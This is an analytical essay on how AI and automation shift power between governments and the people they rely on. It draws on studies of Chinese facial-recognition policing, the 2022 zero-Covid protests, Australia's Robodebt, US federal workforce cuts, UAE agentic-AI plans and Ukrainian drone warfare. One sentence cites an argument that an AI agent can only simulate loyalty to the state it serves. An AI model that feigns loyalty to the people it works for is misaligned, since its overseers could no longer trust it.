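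Police purchases rose most in the quarter after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government between province and county) was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. A local boom could have produced both the protests and the money for cameras, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather as a more accidental cause of unrest. When people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm in another city may affect whether people there protest too, and the storm has little to do with the police budget there. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest on such days. Unrest predicted this way increased purchases by more, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Storms can also hurt a local economy, which might affect purchases even without unrest, but adjusting for local income and government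 revenue barely changed the result.

It is harder to tell whether the technology works, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect in prefectures whose police already had more facial recognition, and found that it did. A stock one standard deviation larger reduced the effect by about a quarter, so weather that would normally add 20 incidents in a prefecture would add about 15. The reduction was at least half where police had bought both software and high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as public banks, hospitals and schools also made no difference, which counts against the idea that well-run cities simply have more technology and fewer protests.

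The weather is close to random, but cities choose how much police software to buy, and a city that buys more may also have more informers or tougher officials. Beraja and colleagues found that past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' chances of promotion did not account for the result. The estimate is imprecise, though, and in two of its four versions it passes only a lenient test of statistical significance. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott, although the results were similar for each type. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

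Their most direct evidence that machines are replacing people comes from police recruitment. A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The purchases also increased software development. In the two years after a firm won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent, and some were for commercial customers. Police demand for AI may therefore help automate other work sooner, which would shorten the time in which workers still have leverage.

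### Fewer concessions, more arrests

A government that knows who its opponents are may have less reason to keep everyone else content. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the problem that people under a dictatorship hide what they think, so the ruler can't tell determined opponents from people who merely grumble. He could spend on clinics and pensions for everybody, which won't win over the determined opponents but may keep the grumblers from joining them. If surveillance shows him who the determined opponents are, he can arrest them instead, usually more cheaply.

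Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield, a national police project that began in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras, starting with 660 pilot counties and districts.

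About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005. Their counties then spent more on police, prosecutors and courts than counties elsewhere. Xu estimates the difference at 3.6 or 11.6 percent, depending on the method, and treats these figures as lower and upper bounds. In counties with the new cameras, the number of political prisoners taken each year almost doubled. The absolute increase was small, about one extra prisoner a year for every ten counties, and the difference from other counties had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents may have learned to hide.

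Welfare spending still grew in the counties that finished the first phase early, but by about 31 million yuan less per county than it otherwise would have. Agricultural spending also grew more slowly. The shortfall in social and agricultural spending was about 60 percent larger than the rise in security spending, so Xu argues that the counties weren't merely moving money from welfare to the police.

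The spending results need some caution because Xu identified the early finishers from awards that the ministry gave for excellent work. These places may simply have had more energetic police chiefs who were also good at winning budgets. Spending in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2005, which makes this less likely, but the data cover only two years afterwards. If Xu is right, surveillance can deprive citizens of concessions as well as the chance to protest. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites make concessions because they fear revolt, and China's local governments seem to have conceded less once they could anticipate unrest.

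Surveillance can create work for police before it starts to replace them. Xu found higher police spending, while Beraja and colleagues found less police hiring. These findings can both be true because the first databases gave officers names to follow up, whereas facial recognition, bought years later, could do some of a patrol's work.

### What police can demand from a ruler

As long as a ruler needs police, they can charge for their help. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models a ruler who pays a security agency to stop opponents from organizing. The agency can exploit him politically, by using its power to claim more of his income, or through corruption, by making money on the side. Sun Lijun, a former deputy minister of public security in China, was accused of both. Communist Party investigators accused him of building a clique within the police, and in September 2022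 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for crimes that included taking huge bribes.

In the version with politics alone, the ruler has resources of 1. He gives the agency a budget B and promises it a share s of what is left. The agency spends p on protecting him, and p is also his chance of survival. It uses the rest of its budget, B − p, to increase its share by the same amount. If the regime falls, neither gets anything. The agency's expected income is

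p(s + B − p)(1 − B).

Dragu and Przeworski show in an appendix that if s, the agency's share of the ruler's remaining resources, is smaller than B, its protection budget, the agency spends (B + s)/2 on protection and uses the rest against the ruler. It devotes its whole budget to protection only if s is at least as large as B. A ruler who wants more protection must therefore also give his police a larger share of everything else. If he sets s equal to B, his expected income is B(1 − B)², which peaks at about 0.15 when B is one third. He then spends a third of his resources on protection, gives the agency a third of the remainder and survives with a probability of one third.

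Opportunities for corruption can make both the ruler and the agency worse off. In the extreme case, where the agency keeps the full value of whatever it diverts, the ruler cuts its budget to a quarter and his chance of survival drops to a quarter. The agency also earns less on average, because the regime that funds it falls more often.

Dragu and Przeworski don't consider machines, but a simple change to their model suggests how machines would affect the ruler. If machines did the agency's work and needed no share, the ruler's expected income would be B(1 − B). He would spend half his resources on protection, survive with a probability of one half and expect an income of 0.25. These numbers depend on the model's simple assumptions and don't predict how long any real ruler will last. The more important result is that the ruler gains, because he no longer has to buy his guards' loyalty. Xu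 similarly suggests that digital surveillance may reduce dictators' reliance on soldiers, and so the risk of a military coup, but leaves this for others to test.

People would still have to maintain the machines, and the few engineers with the passwords might each demand more than a police officer did. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run because an AI agent can only simulate loyalty to the Party and the state can't deter it with prison. The argument has some force for systems that choose their own actions, but much less for a program that matches faces. The model also omits sympathy with a crowd, a danger to the ruler that was important in Tunisia. Its police can only neglect their work or bargain for more.

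### The autumn of 2022

Tens of thousands of protests take place in China every year, usually over local matters such as unpaid wages or land. In 2022 the government's zero-Covid policy gave people across the country a shared grievance. The policy aimed to end every outbreak through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. A health code on each person's phone determined where they could go.

In June, people whose savings were frozen in several rural banks planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. Officials turned the health codes of 1,317 depositors red, which kept them off public transport and out of most buildings. After a public outcry, the city punished five officials. Depositors gathered again in July, and men in plain clothes beat them. Software had let officials restrict depositors' travel without physical force, but clearing a crowd still required people.

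Zhengzhou also has the world's largest iPhone factory, where Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, employed about 200,000 workers. Many fled on foot in October after an outbreak, and local officials helped to recruit replacements. On 22 November new recruits began protesting, saying Foxconn had changed the terms of their promised bonuses. Some smashed surveillance cameras, and police beat some of the protesters. Foxconn then apologized, promised to honour the original terms and offered 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, to anyone who agreed to leave. Its revenue that month was 11 percent lower than a year earlier. Foxconn could not easily do without these workers just before Christmas, which gave them enough leverage to win money, but they gained no lasting right to organize.

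On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats killed ten people in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Much of the region had been under lockdown for over three months, and many people believed that Covid barriers had trapped the residents or delayed the fire engines, which officials denied. Protests spread from Ürümqi to Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and other cities, and to dozens of universities. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no slogan to search for. In Shanghai some called on Xi Jinping, the head of the Communist Party, to step down. On 7 December the government dropped most of its zero-Covid policy.

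Surveillance had failed to stop these crowds from forming, although Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down early. This failure is consistent with Beraja and colleagues' results, because their method removes anything that affects all prefectures in the same quarter. It can therefore test whether facial recognition reduces local unrest, but not whether it can contain a national wave. Xu's theory that surveillance is most useful against a few committed organizers also helps to explain the failure, since lockdowns had angered people who had never been on a watchlist.

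### Why zero-Covid ended

The government had started to relax the policy before the protests, shortening quarantine on 11 November and ending the tracing of contacts of contacts. The protests may still have sped up the final retreat. Several cities had tightened their rules again by 21 November as infections rose. After the weekend of protests, many cities loosened their rules, including Guangzhou, which still had thousands of new cases a day. According to European officials, Xi told a visiting EU leader on 1 December that the protesters were mainly students, frustrated after three years of Covid.

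Contagion explains the timing equally well. The Omicron variant spread too easily for testing and quarantine to contain it, and by 27 November China was reporting about 40,000 new infections a day, a record. Local officials may have given up because they were losing control of the outbreak. China abandoned its controls at the start of winter, while many people over 80 still lacked a booster dose. This haste suggests that something upset a slower plan, but either the virus or the protests could have done so.

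Economic pressure explains the decision to change course better than it explains the timing. Local governments were paying for repeated tests while their land-sale revenue fell by 23 percent over the year. The economy grew by 3 percent in 2022, against a target of about 5.5 percent. These pressures had built up over months, and none worsened sharply in the last week of November. Most plausibly, cost and contagion had made the policy unsustainable, and the protests brought its end forward by weeks or perhaps a few months.

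Workers mattered mainly through those costs. The city protesters withheld very little labor, since most of them gathered at night or on campus. But the lockdowns themselves kept people from their jobs, and the government could see their absence reduce output and tax revenue. A state with automated factories could have kept people indoors longer at much less expense.

### The police response

Police filled the protest sites in Shanghai and Beijing within days and stopped passers-by to search their phones for foreign apps and VPNs. Some protesters in Beijing had covered their faces, but officers still called them because phone records showed they had been near the demonstrations. In the following weeks, police detained some participants, including Cao Zhixin, a young book editor who had recorded a video asking people not to let her disappear. She was released on bail in April 2023.

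Surveillance helped police more after the protests than before them. A crowd normally protects its members because officers can't arrest everyone, but phone records let police wait until people had gone home and visit them one at a time. Unlike the soldiers in Moscow in 1991, the officers never had to decide whether to shoot. Two officers questioning a student in her flat are less likely to refuse orders than a line of police facing thousands of people. A government can therefore make refusal rarer without replacing its police, by giving them easier orders.

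The government gave the whole country what the protesters wanted and punished some of those who had asked for it, whereas Xu's theory might suggest a choice between concessions and repression. Protests continued after the arrests. In February 2023 thousands of pensioners demonstrated in Wuhan, and others in Dalian, against cuts to the payments into their personal medical accounts. They were retired and had no work to withhold, but surveillance did not stop them from protesting.

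### Language models and police robots

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI has greatly reduced the money and labour needed for mass surveillance. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, could do the same for censorship. Older filters look for forbidden words and images, so people get round them with puns and allusions, and platforms employ large teams of reviewers to catch what the filters miss. Language models could do some of the reviewers' work because they can often interpret allusions.

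China already censors chatbots. Since August 2023, rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and companies test their models on sensitive questions before release. A user who asks about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 will usually get a refusal or the official line, without a human censor seeing the question.

Less public evidence exists about language models that monitor what people write elsewhere. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a model that would flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police. The leak showed that somebody was building such a system, but not who ran it or how widely it was used. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, reported in 2025 that it had banned accounts whose users wanted help with tools for monitoring social media, apparently for Chinese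 authorities. A sales pitch or proposal for such a tool doesn't prove that it works. Some Chinese police forces announced the same year that they had installed models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for office tasks such as searching records and drafting documents. Using the models this way saves clerks time, but officers still make the arrests.

Chinese police robots have so far been more useful for publicity than for policing. In December 2024 a ball-shaped robot patrolled with officers in Wenzhou, and its maker advertised equipment such as a net launcher. In early 2025 a humanoid robot joined a police patrol in Shenzhen, where it waved and shook hands. Neither patrol showed that a robot could arrest someone who resisted or hold a street against a crowd. In December 2025 police in Hangzhou introduced a robot that directs traffic, which is a real job, but one in which drivers mostly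 want to cooperate.

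## Automated administration in Australia and the United States

Robots can't yet make arrests, but in many countries software already decides who gets a benefit, a fine or a tax bill. Clerks used to make these decisions. A clerk may notice that the figures in a file can't be right, give a family the benefit of the doubt, leave an unjust case at the bottom of the pile, leak an instruction to a newspaper or resign. Software does none of this unless somebody designs it to.

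Fisher (2025) argues in *Liberty by Design* that employees' ability to refuse orders or speak out limits their leaders even when nobody uses it. Leaders often avoid breaking the law because they expect that somebody would report them. He warns that a fully automated ministry may have nobody left to report them.

### How discretion moves to the designers

In a 1980 book, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have considerable discretion over benefits or penalties. He argued that their decisions and routines in effect become public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

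*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two Dutch agencies lost most of the officials who decided individual cases. The officials who awarded student grants once had enormous freedom. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department sometimes turned down students he had seen arriving by car. In the 1960s, computers began to store files and print letters. By the early 1980s, they also produced proposed decisions, which an official mostly accepted by pressing a button. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, clerks only typed in the forms, and a person considered a case only if the student objected.

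Dutch speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could drop the case, and a judge could consider why the driver had been in a hurry. Cameras and a central collection agency then took over, and software issued most fines without anyone looking at them. A new law also stopped prosecutors from reducing a fine when a road sign was missing.

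Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation moved the power to interpret rules from clerks to system designers, who decide how to define a vague term or which databases to connect. In the student-grant system, the designers interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. A designer's mistake like this affects everybody's cases, not just those one clerk handles. The clerks' power to refuse also passes to the designers.

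Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and say it works best where the law consists of if-then rules. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing could be automated in the same way. Language models may extend automation beyond those limits, since they can read a letter of explanation and apply a vague standard to it.

### Robodebt

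Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler technology. The Department of Human Services proposed it to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010, and the government adopted it in the 2015 budget. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme relied heavily on income averaging. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only annual totals. The department's system divided the person's total by the number of fortnights and treated the result as their earnings for each one.

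Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all, then leaves his job to go to university. For the remaining 13 fortnights of the tax year he earns nothing and receives a student benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, a claimant can earn A$300 a fortnight without penalty and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. He was entitled to every payment because he had no earnings while he was claiming. But averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so he appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. That is A$700 over the limit, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$350 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a false debt of A$4,550.

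Income averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year. *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who advised the commission, explains that many people on benefits have earnings that vary during the year. Students were especially likely to get false debts because the Australian tax year starts in July, in the middle of the academic year.

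Before Robodebt, a compliance officer investigated when tax records didn't match what a person had reported, and could ask the employer for payslips. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income to calculate a debt, but they handled only about 20,000 cases a year. Once the system went online in 2016, the department sent as many as 20,000 letters a week. It expected people to find the payslips themselves, some of them several years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't prove what they had earned, the system averaged their income and calculated a debt, often without an officer checking it.

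According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. That November, it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, records that the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologized in June 2020. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

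### The officials who knew

The commission's next findings count against the theory that human officials protect citizens. Amy Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that people knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging incomes in this way would be unlawful without new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet said no new law was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the practice was unlawful, but the department left that advice in draft and continued the practice.

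Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, also objected, writing to the head of her department in 2017 to explain how the scheme produced false debts. The same year a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal his rulings or apply them to anyone else. Outside watchdogs didn't stop the scheme either, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the commission criticized the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner's office.

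Automation may be partly to blame, but it doesn't excuse the lawyers and senior managers. In the old system Taylor could have asked employers for payslips and kept false debts out of her own cases, and a few hundred officers doing the same would have slowed the scheme down. Under Robodebt, the debts went out whatever she thought of them. The lawyers' and managers' work had not been automated, and they had the authority to stop the scheme or at least make their doubts public. Most of them seem to have kept quiet because ministers wanted the savings. Human officials are a safeguard only if enough of them are willing to displease their superiors, and too few in Canberra were willing to do so during those four years.

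More advanced AI would not necessarily have done better. A language model might have identified the legal problem in seconds, but the department's own lawyers had already told the department about it. The people who received the letters could do little without help from courts, lawyers and journalists, and many of them depended on the department for their income.

### Cuts in the American civil service

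In January 2025 President Donald Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team under the businessman Elon Musk, to shrink the US government. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) covers 22 of the largest federal agencies and was published by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The 22 agencies' civilian workforce fell 11.3 percent, from about 2.27 million in December 2024 to 2.01 million in January 2026. The Department of Education lost 46 percent of its staff and the Treasury 26 percent, but the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration police, lost less than 1 percent. Immigration enforcement, national security and public safety jobs could be exempt from a federal hiring freeze.

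The decline in the US federal workforce appears to have nearly stopped since 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted a net loss of almost 256,000 workers for that year. *Workforce Changes*, from the Office of Personnel Management, puts the net loss at 258,108 by September 2026, although some defence figures are missing.

These figures don't show how many jobs software took over, but the way people left suggests it was few. Of the 378,000 who left in 2025, 83 percent retired or resigned. About 129,000 of them had accepted deferred resignation, which gave them several months' paid leave before they went. Only 1.7 percent were formally laid off. A government replacing clerks with software would normally choose which clerks to lose, but most of these employees decided for themselves. Agencies later refilled 20,600 of the vacated posts, according to *Agencies backfilled 20,600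 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026). The personnel office disputed that analysis but said it also showed that around 85 percent of those who took the offer had not been replaced. An empty post may mean that a machine does the work, that colleagues do more, or that nobody does it.

### AI at the tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, is the best place to look for AI replacing government workers, because the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised it. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* reports that he told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would help make up for the lost staff. The agency's list of AI uses has grown from 10 in 2022 to 129, but auditors found that the cuts had also removed the people who were supposed to build and run the systems.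 One AI team lost half its members and paused or stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects. An official said the agency might shelve a model that selects tax returns for audit because it might not have enough staff to do the audits.

The agency's technology department also lost staff. FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump* describes an inspector general's report that counts reassigned employees as well as those who left. Frank Bisignano, the head of the IRS, told senators in 2026 that the cuts had done no harm and that the agency had just completed its most successful filing season, thanks largely to technology. Senate Democrats disputed this. Both sides may be partly right, because processing ordinary returns takes little human judgement and could continue for some time without most of the staff, while auditing a company that hides its profits takes much more judgement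 and probably couldn't.

By October 2026 Bisignano was promoting an "AI-first IRS". Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reports that the agency had hired more than 4,000 people that year, though its headcount had hardly changed. An inspector general found that the reduced headcount was still in line with past levels but that many experienced employees had left, according to Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*. So far, the government has cut IRS jobs before automating the work, which it hopes to do later.

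Staff cuts can still lead to automation without anyone planning it. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department official said staff losses had made it "untenable" to keep a person checking what AI systems do. If a department has too few people to review a program's decisions, it must either stop using the program or let the decisions stand. The veterans' department encountered the danger of letting them stand in 2025, when a DOGE programmer used AI to pick out contracts to cancel. ProPublica reported that the tool had mistaken some contracts worth about $35,000 for contracts worth $34 million.

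### Refusing access, and going to court

Several officials resisted DOGE in early 2025. David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the Treasury, left at the end of January after refusing to give Musk's associates access to the system that makes most federal payments. Michelle King, the acting head of the Social Security Administration, left in February after a similar dispute over personal records. Twenty-one technology specialists whom DOGE had inherited from an earlier government team resigned together that month, saying they would not help endanger people's data or public services.

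Their refusals delayed DOGE by days at most. The Treasury secretary could approve access once Lebryk had left, and a more cooperative official took over from King. But the departures alerted the public, and states, unions and campaigners sued.

The officials' position was also less clear than that of the German officials who turned Kapp away in 1920. Trump had won an election, and his supporters argued that career staff had no right to keep an elected president's team out of the government's computers. Their opponents replied that privacy laws bind presidents too. If officials can refuse orders to protect citizens, they might also use that power to frustrate a government that citizens have just elected.

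In February 2025 a federal court in New York barred DOGE staff from the Treasury's payment systems, though it later allowed access to people who had received training. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE see Social Security records while the case over those records continued. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that four agencies gave auditors incomplete information and two did not engage with them. The auditors therefore couldn't be sure that DOGE had protected the public's data.

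Courts also suspended many of the dismissals. Two judges ordered around 20 agencies to take back employees still on probation, and another judge paused mass layoffs at a similar number, but higher courts put all three orders on hold. In September 2025 a judge ruled that the personnel office had no authority to make other agencies dismiss their probationary staff, and the government appealed. A court halted another round of layoffs in October, and Congress then cancelled those layoffs and blocked new ones until the end of January 2026. These rulings affected thousands of people, but the government had reduced its workforce mainly by persuading people to leave, which is harder for a judge to reverse. Formal layoffs and probationary dismissals together made up only 3.5 percent of departures.

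### The Emirates' plan for AI agents

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than the United States in announcing that software will do government work. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* sets a target of moving half of all government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. AI agents are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt these agents.

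Some agents already complete transactions. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes a service in Abu Dhabi that renews certain licences before anyone applies, and an assistant in Ajman that renews trade licences. Other services are still in development. The federal government's first four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, mostly help staff, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* quotes the minister in charge as saying that agentic AI "does not replace people". The government plans to train 80,000 employees to use it.

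A minister whose career depends on reaching the 50 percent target has a good reason to count generously. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, a finance company executive says the target is achievable if it includes services in which AI merely assists, but that concerns about trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. A better measure would be how many services would keep running if the staff walked out. The UAE bans strikes and most of its residents are foreigners, so its government has less to fear from a walkout than most governments do, and automation would take less leverage from its officials.

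Albania took a smaller step in September 2025, when its prime minister named a chatbot called Diella minister for public procurement and promised that it would keep corruption out of government contracts. Officials and software firms still have to write the tender rules and decide what information the system receives, so anyone who wants to rig a contract now has good reason to approach them.

### The case for automating administration

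Officials' discretion has often harmed the people it was supposed to help. For decades, registrars in the American South could decide whether an applicant had passed a literacy test, and they used this power to keep Black citizens from voting. A program that applied the same published rule to every applicant would have registered many of them, if the state legislature had wanted a fair rule. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on similar agencies that found decisions became legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them. The review *Digital discretion* concludes that computers can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public services, but may weaken professional judgement and officials' relationships with the people they serve.

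Automation should also make each extra decision cheaper, but the American cuts are not a good test of this. A Reuters analysis reported in KSL's *Federal workforce drops to lowest level in at least a decade* found that the government had spent 3 percent more on salaries since Trump's return than in the same period under his predecessor. Fox Business' *Numbers show how much Trump has slashed government workforce* reports that the White House expects to save $29 billion a year. The difference may be partly due to timing, because people on deferred resignation were still drawing pay.

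Software can keep a complete record of every decision and the rule behind it, unlike a clerk who deliberately loses a file. This helped even with Robodebt, because the system had repeatedly made the same mistake and the government could identify the averaged debts and cancel them all. If thousands of officers had each misjudged people in their own way, every victim might have needed a separate appeal. But records help only if outsiders can see them. Collins (2026), in *GAO Report Reveals Gaps in IRS AI Workforce Planning, Inventory Management*, notes that the tax agency's list of AI uses left out tools that support criminal investigations, where a mistake could send somebody to prison.

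For benefits and licences, these advantages may well outweigh the loss of sympathetic clerks, especially if appeals go to a person who can overrule the software. The risk is what else a government can do with the same systems.

### Why both orders run through the tax office

Governments use the same records to raise money and to find people. In April 2025 the US Treasury agreed to let immigration police ask the IRS for the addresses of certain people they were investigating or trying to deport. The acting head of the IRS, Melanie Krause, decided to resign. Many of these immigrants had given the IRS their addresses in order to pay tax on their wages, which it had long encouraged by promising confidentiality. The IRS handed over about 47,000 addresses in August, three months before a federal judge blocked the arrangement.

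Administration therefore affects citizens' leverage in either order. If AI automates production first, officials are among the last people who can protect everyone else, by refusing to cut off a critic's income or hide a favoured company's profits. Once software does the officials' work, only soldiers and police can still protect others by refusing orders.

If a government automates force first, workers can still strike, but they need to eat during the strike. Software that connects employers' payroll reports with benefit and bank records could identify everyone who stopped work on Monday and suspend their payments by Tuesday. A ministry's clerks could do this too, but it would take longer, and some of them would have relatives on strike. The system doesn't require robots that can fight, and most of the databases already exist. Police or machines sent to arrest the organizers would need the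 same names and addresses from those databases.

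## The war in Ukraine and the military race to automate

An army that falls behind its enemy may lose the war, so it is under more pressure to automate quickly than a benefit office, which can move as slowly as its ministers and budget allow. The war between Russia and Ukraine shows how that pressure can lead armies to automate sooner. Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale invasion since February 2022 with a much smaller population than Russia's, and it still needs people to run its farms, railways and arms factories.

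Mykhailo Fedorov says in Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* that drones cause about 95 percent of Russian front-line casualties. He was Ukraine's defence minister for six months, until President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026. He built up the country's drone forces and has since founded a defence company, so he has reason to prefer a high figure. Most drones still have pilots, who can refuse to fly them. Citizens' leverage over the army depends on how many people like them it needs and what those people still decide.

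### The assault near Lyptsi

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only machines in the first wave. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) relayed the brigade's announcement on 20 December. A fuller account, The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), relies on the brigade's officers. Their commander gave them a week to organize the attack, and their superiors half expected to lose the machines early. Crews rehearsed three times. Around 30 drones then attacked for an hour or two. They included ground robots with machine guns or explosives, small aircraft that pilots crashed into their targets, and larger aircraft that dropped bombs.

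Fewer than 100 soldiers took part in the assault, counting planners and support staff, or about three people for every drone. Each drone had its own pilot, and no software coordinated them as a swarm. In *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, a staff officer with the call sign Shuhai explains that planners had to map every pit and trench on the route. They updated the maps almost daily because a rainstorm could change the ground. Even so, one ground robot got stuck, and a gun turret bogged down on its way back.

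Infantry moved in as soon as the robots had finished, and Ukrainian troops still held the position two months later. The American magazine Palladium describes the robots setting up a defensive perimeter with no Ukrainian on the battlefield, but the officers say this was true only for the first hour or two.

A commander who wanted the same machines to attack a crowd in Kharkiv would have needed most of those soldiers to cooperate. But the pilots were far from the fighting, so they had less reason to refuse out of fear, and they couldn't hear anyone calling on them to stop. In Moscow in 1991, soldiers were close enough to talk to the crowds.

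### Thirty thousand missions a month

Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has ground robots. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives the defence ministry's count of 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. The monthly figures in Channel 24's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026) add up to about 171,000 missions in ten months. Monthly growth slowed from 26 percent in August to 10 percent in October. Units earn points for each confirmed mission and can spend them on equipment, which gives them a reason to log as many as they can.

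The vast majority of robot missions are supply runs. Small Russian drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots carry ammunition, food and water. They also bring back the wounded, lay and clear mines, and sometimes fight.

Robots have had less success in attacks. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated 28 armed robots that advanced on Russian lines near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, with no soldiers alongside. Axe expects this to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots. In September 2026 Fedorov launched a project to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (YAC News, 2026). That this is still a goal suggests that robots can't yet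 reliably do what the infantry did at Lyptsi.

### Why armies replace people

Ukraine's most obvious motive for automating is its shortage of soldiers. Russia has more than three times as many people and, in Shuhai's view, is willing to sacrifice them in suicidal attacks. "Frankly, it's our only option," he says of technology. Soldiers and workers also come from the same shrinking population, so each infantryman a robot replaces could drive a train or build drones. Palladium argues that this makes even an inferior robot worth buying. Fedorov thinks sensors, automated turrets and drones could replace most front-line infantry. The shortage can make workers harder to replace while pushing the army to manage with fewer soldiers.

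Jamming is the strongest pressure to remove the pilot. Pilots need a link to receive video and send commands, and both armies jam the radio signals that carry it. A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone avoids jamming but limits the drone's range. The operator can also mark a target while the picture is clear and let software steer the last stretch, even if the link fails. A drone that needs no link has to find its target by itself. Russia's V2U navigates by comparing its camera picture with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because Ukraine also jams satellite navigation, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Commanders who order such drones want a weapon that still works when the link fails. They may have no objection to human judgement, but these drones also take away the pilot's chance to refuse.

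An army can come to depend on a company for links that survive jamming. In Associated Press' *Ukraine’s push to cripple Russia in Crimea is just getting started* (2026), Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, says that wherever Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX, reaches in Crimea, his forces can destroy even a heavily defended target with three drones on average. SpaceX could switch off that service, so an army that wants to depend on neither pilots nor suppliers has another reason to build weapons that need no link.

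Some attacks leave a person very little time to decide. Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 flies at up to 603 km/h, compared with 185 km/h for propeller drones. If radar detects one 30 km away, defenders have three minutes instead of almost ten. N1's *Ukrajinci razvili novi dron za borbu protiv najbržih ruskih letjelica* reports that Russia launched 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 2,800 in August. In September Ukraine shot down 55 percent of them, compared with the more than 90 percent of propeller drones it had usually stopped.

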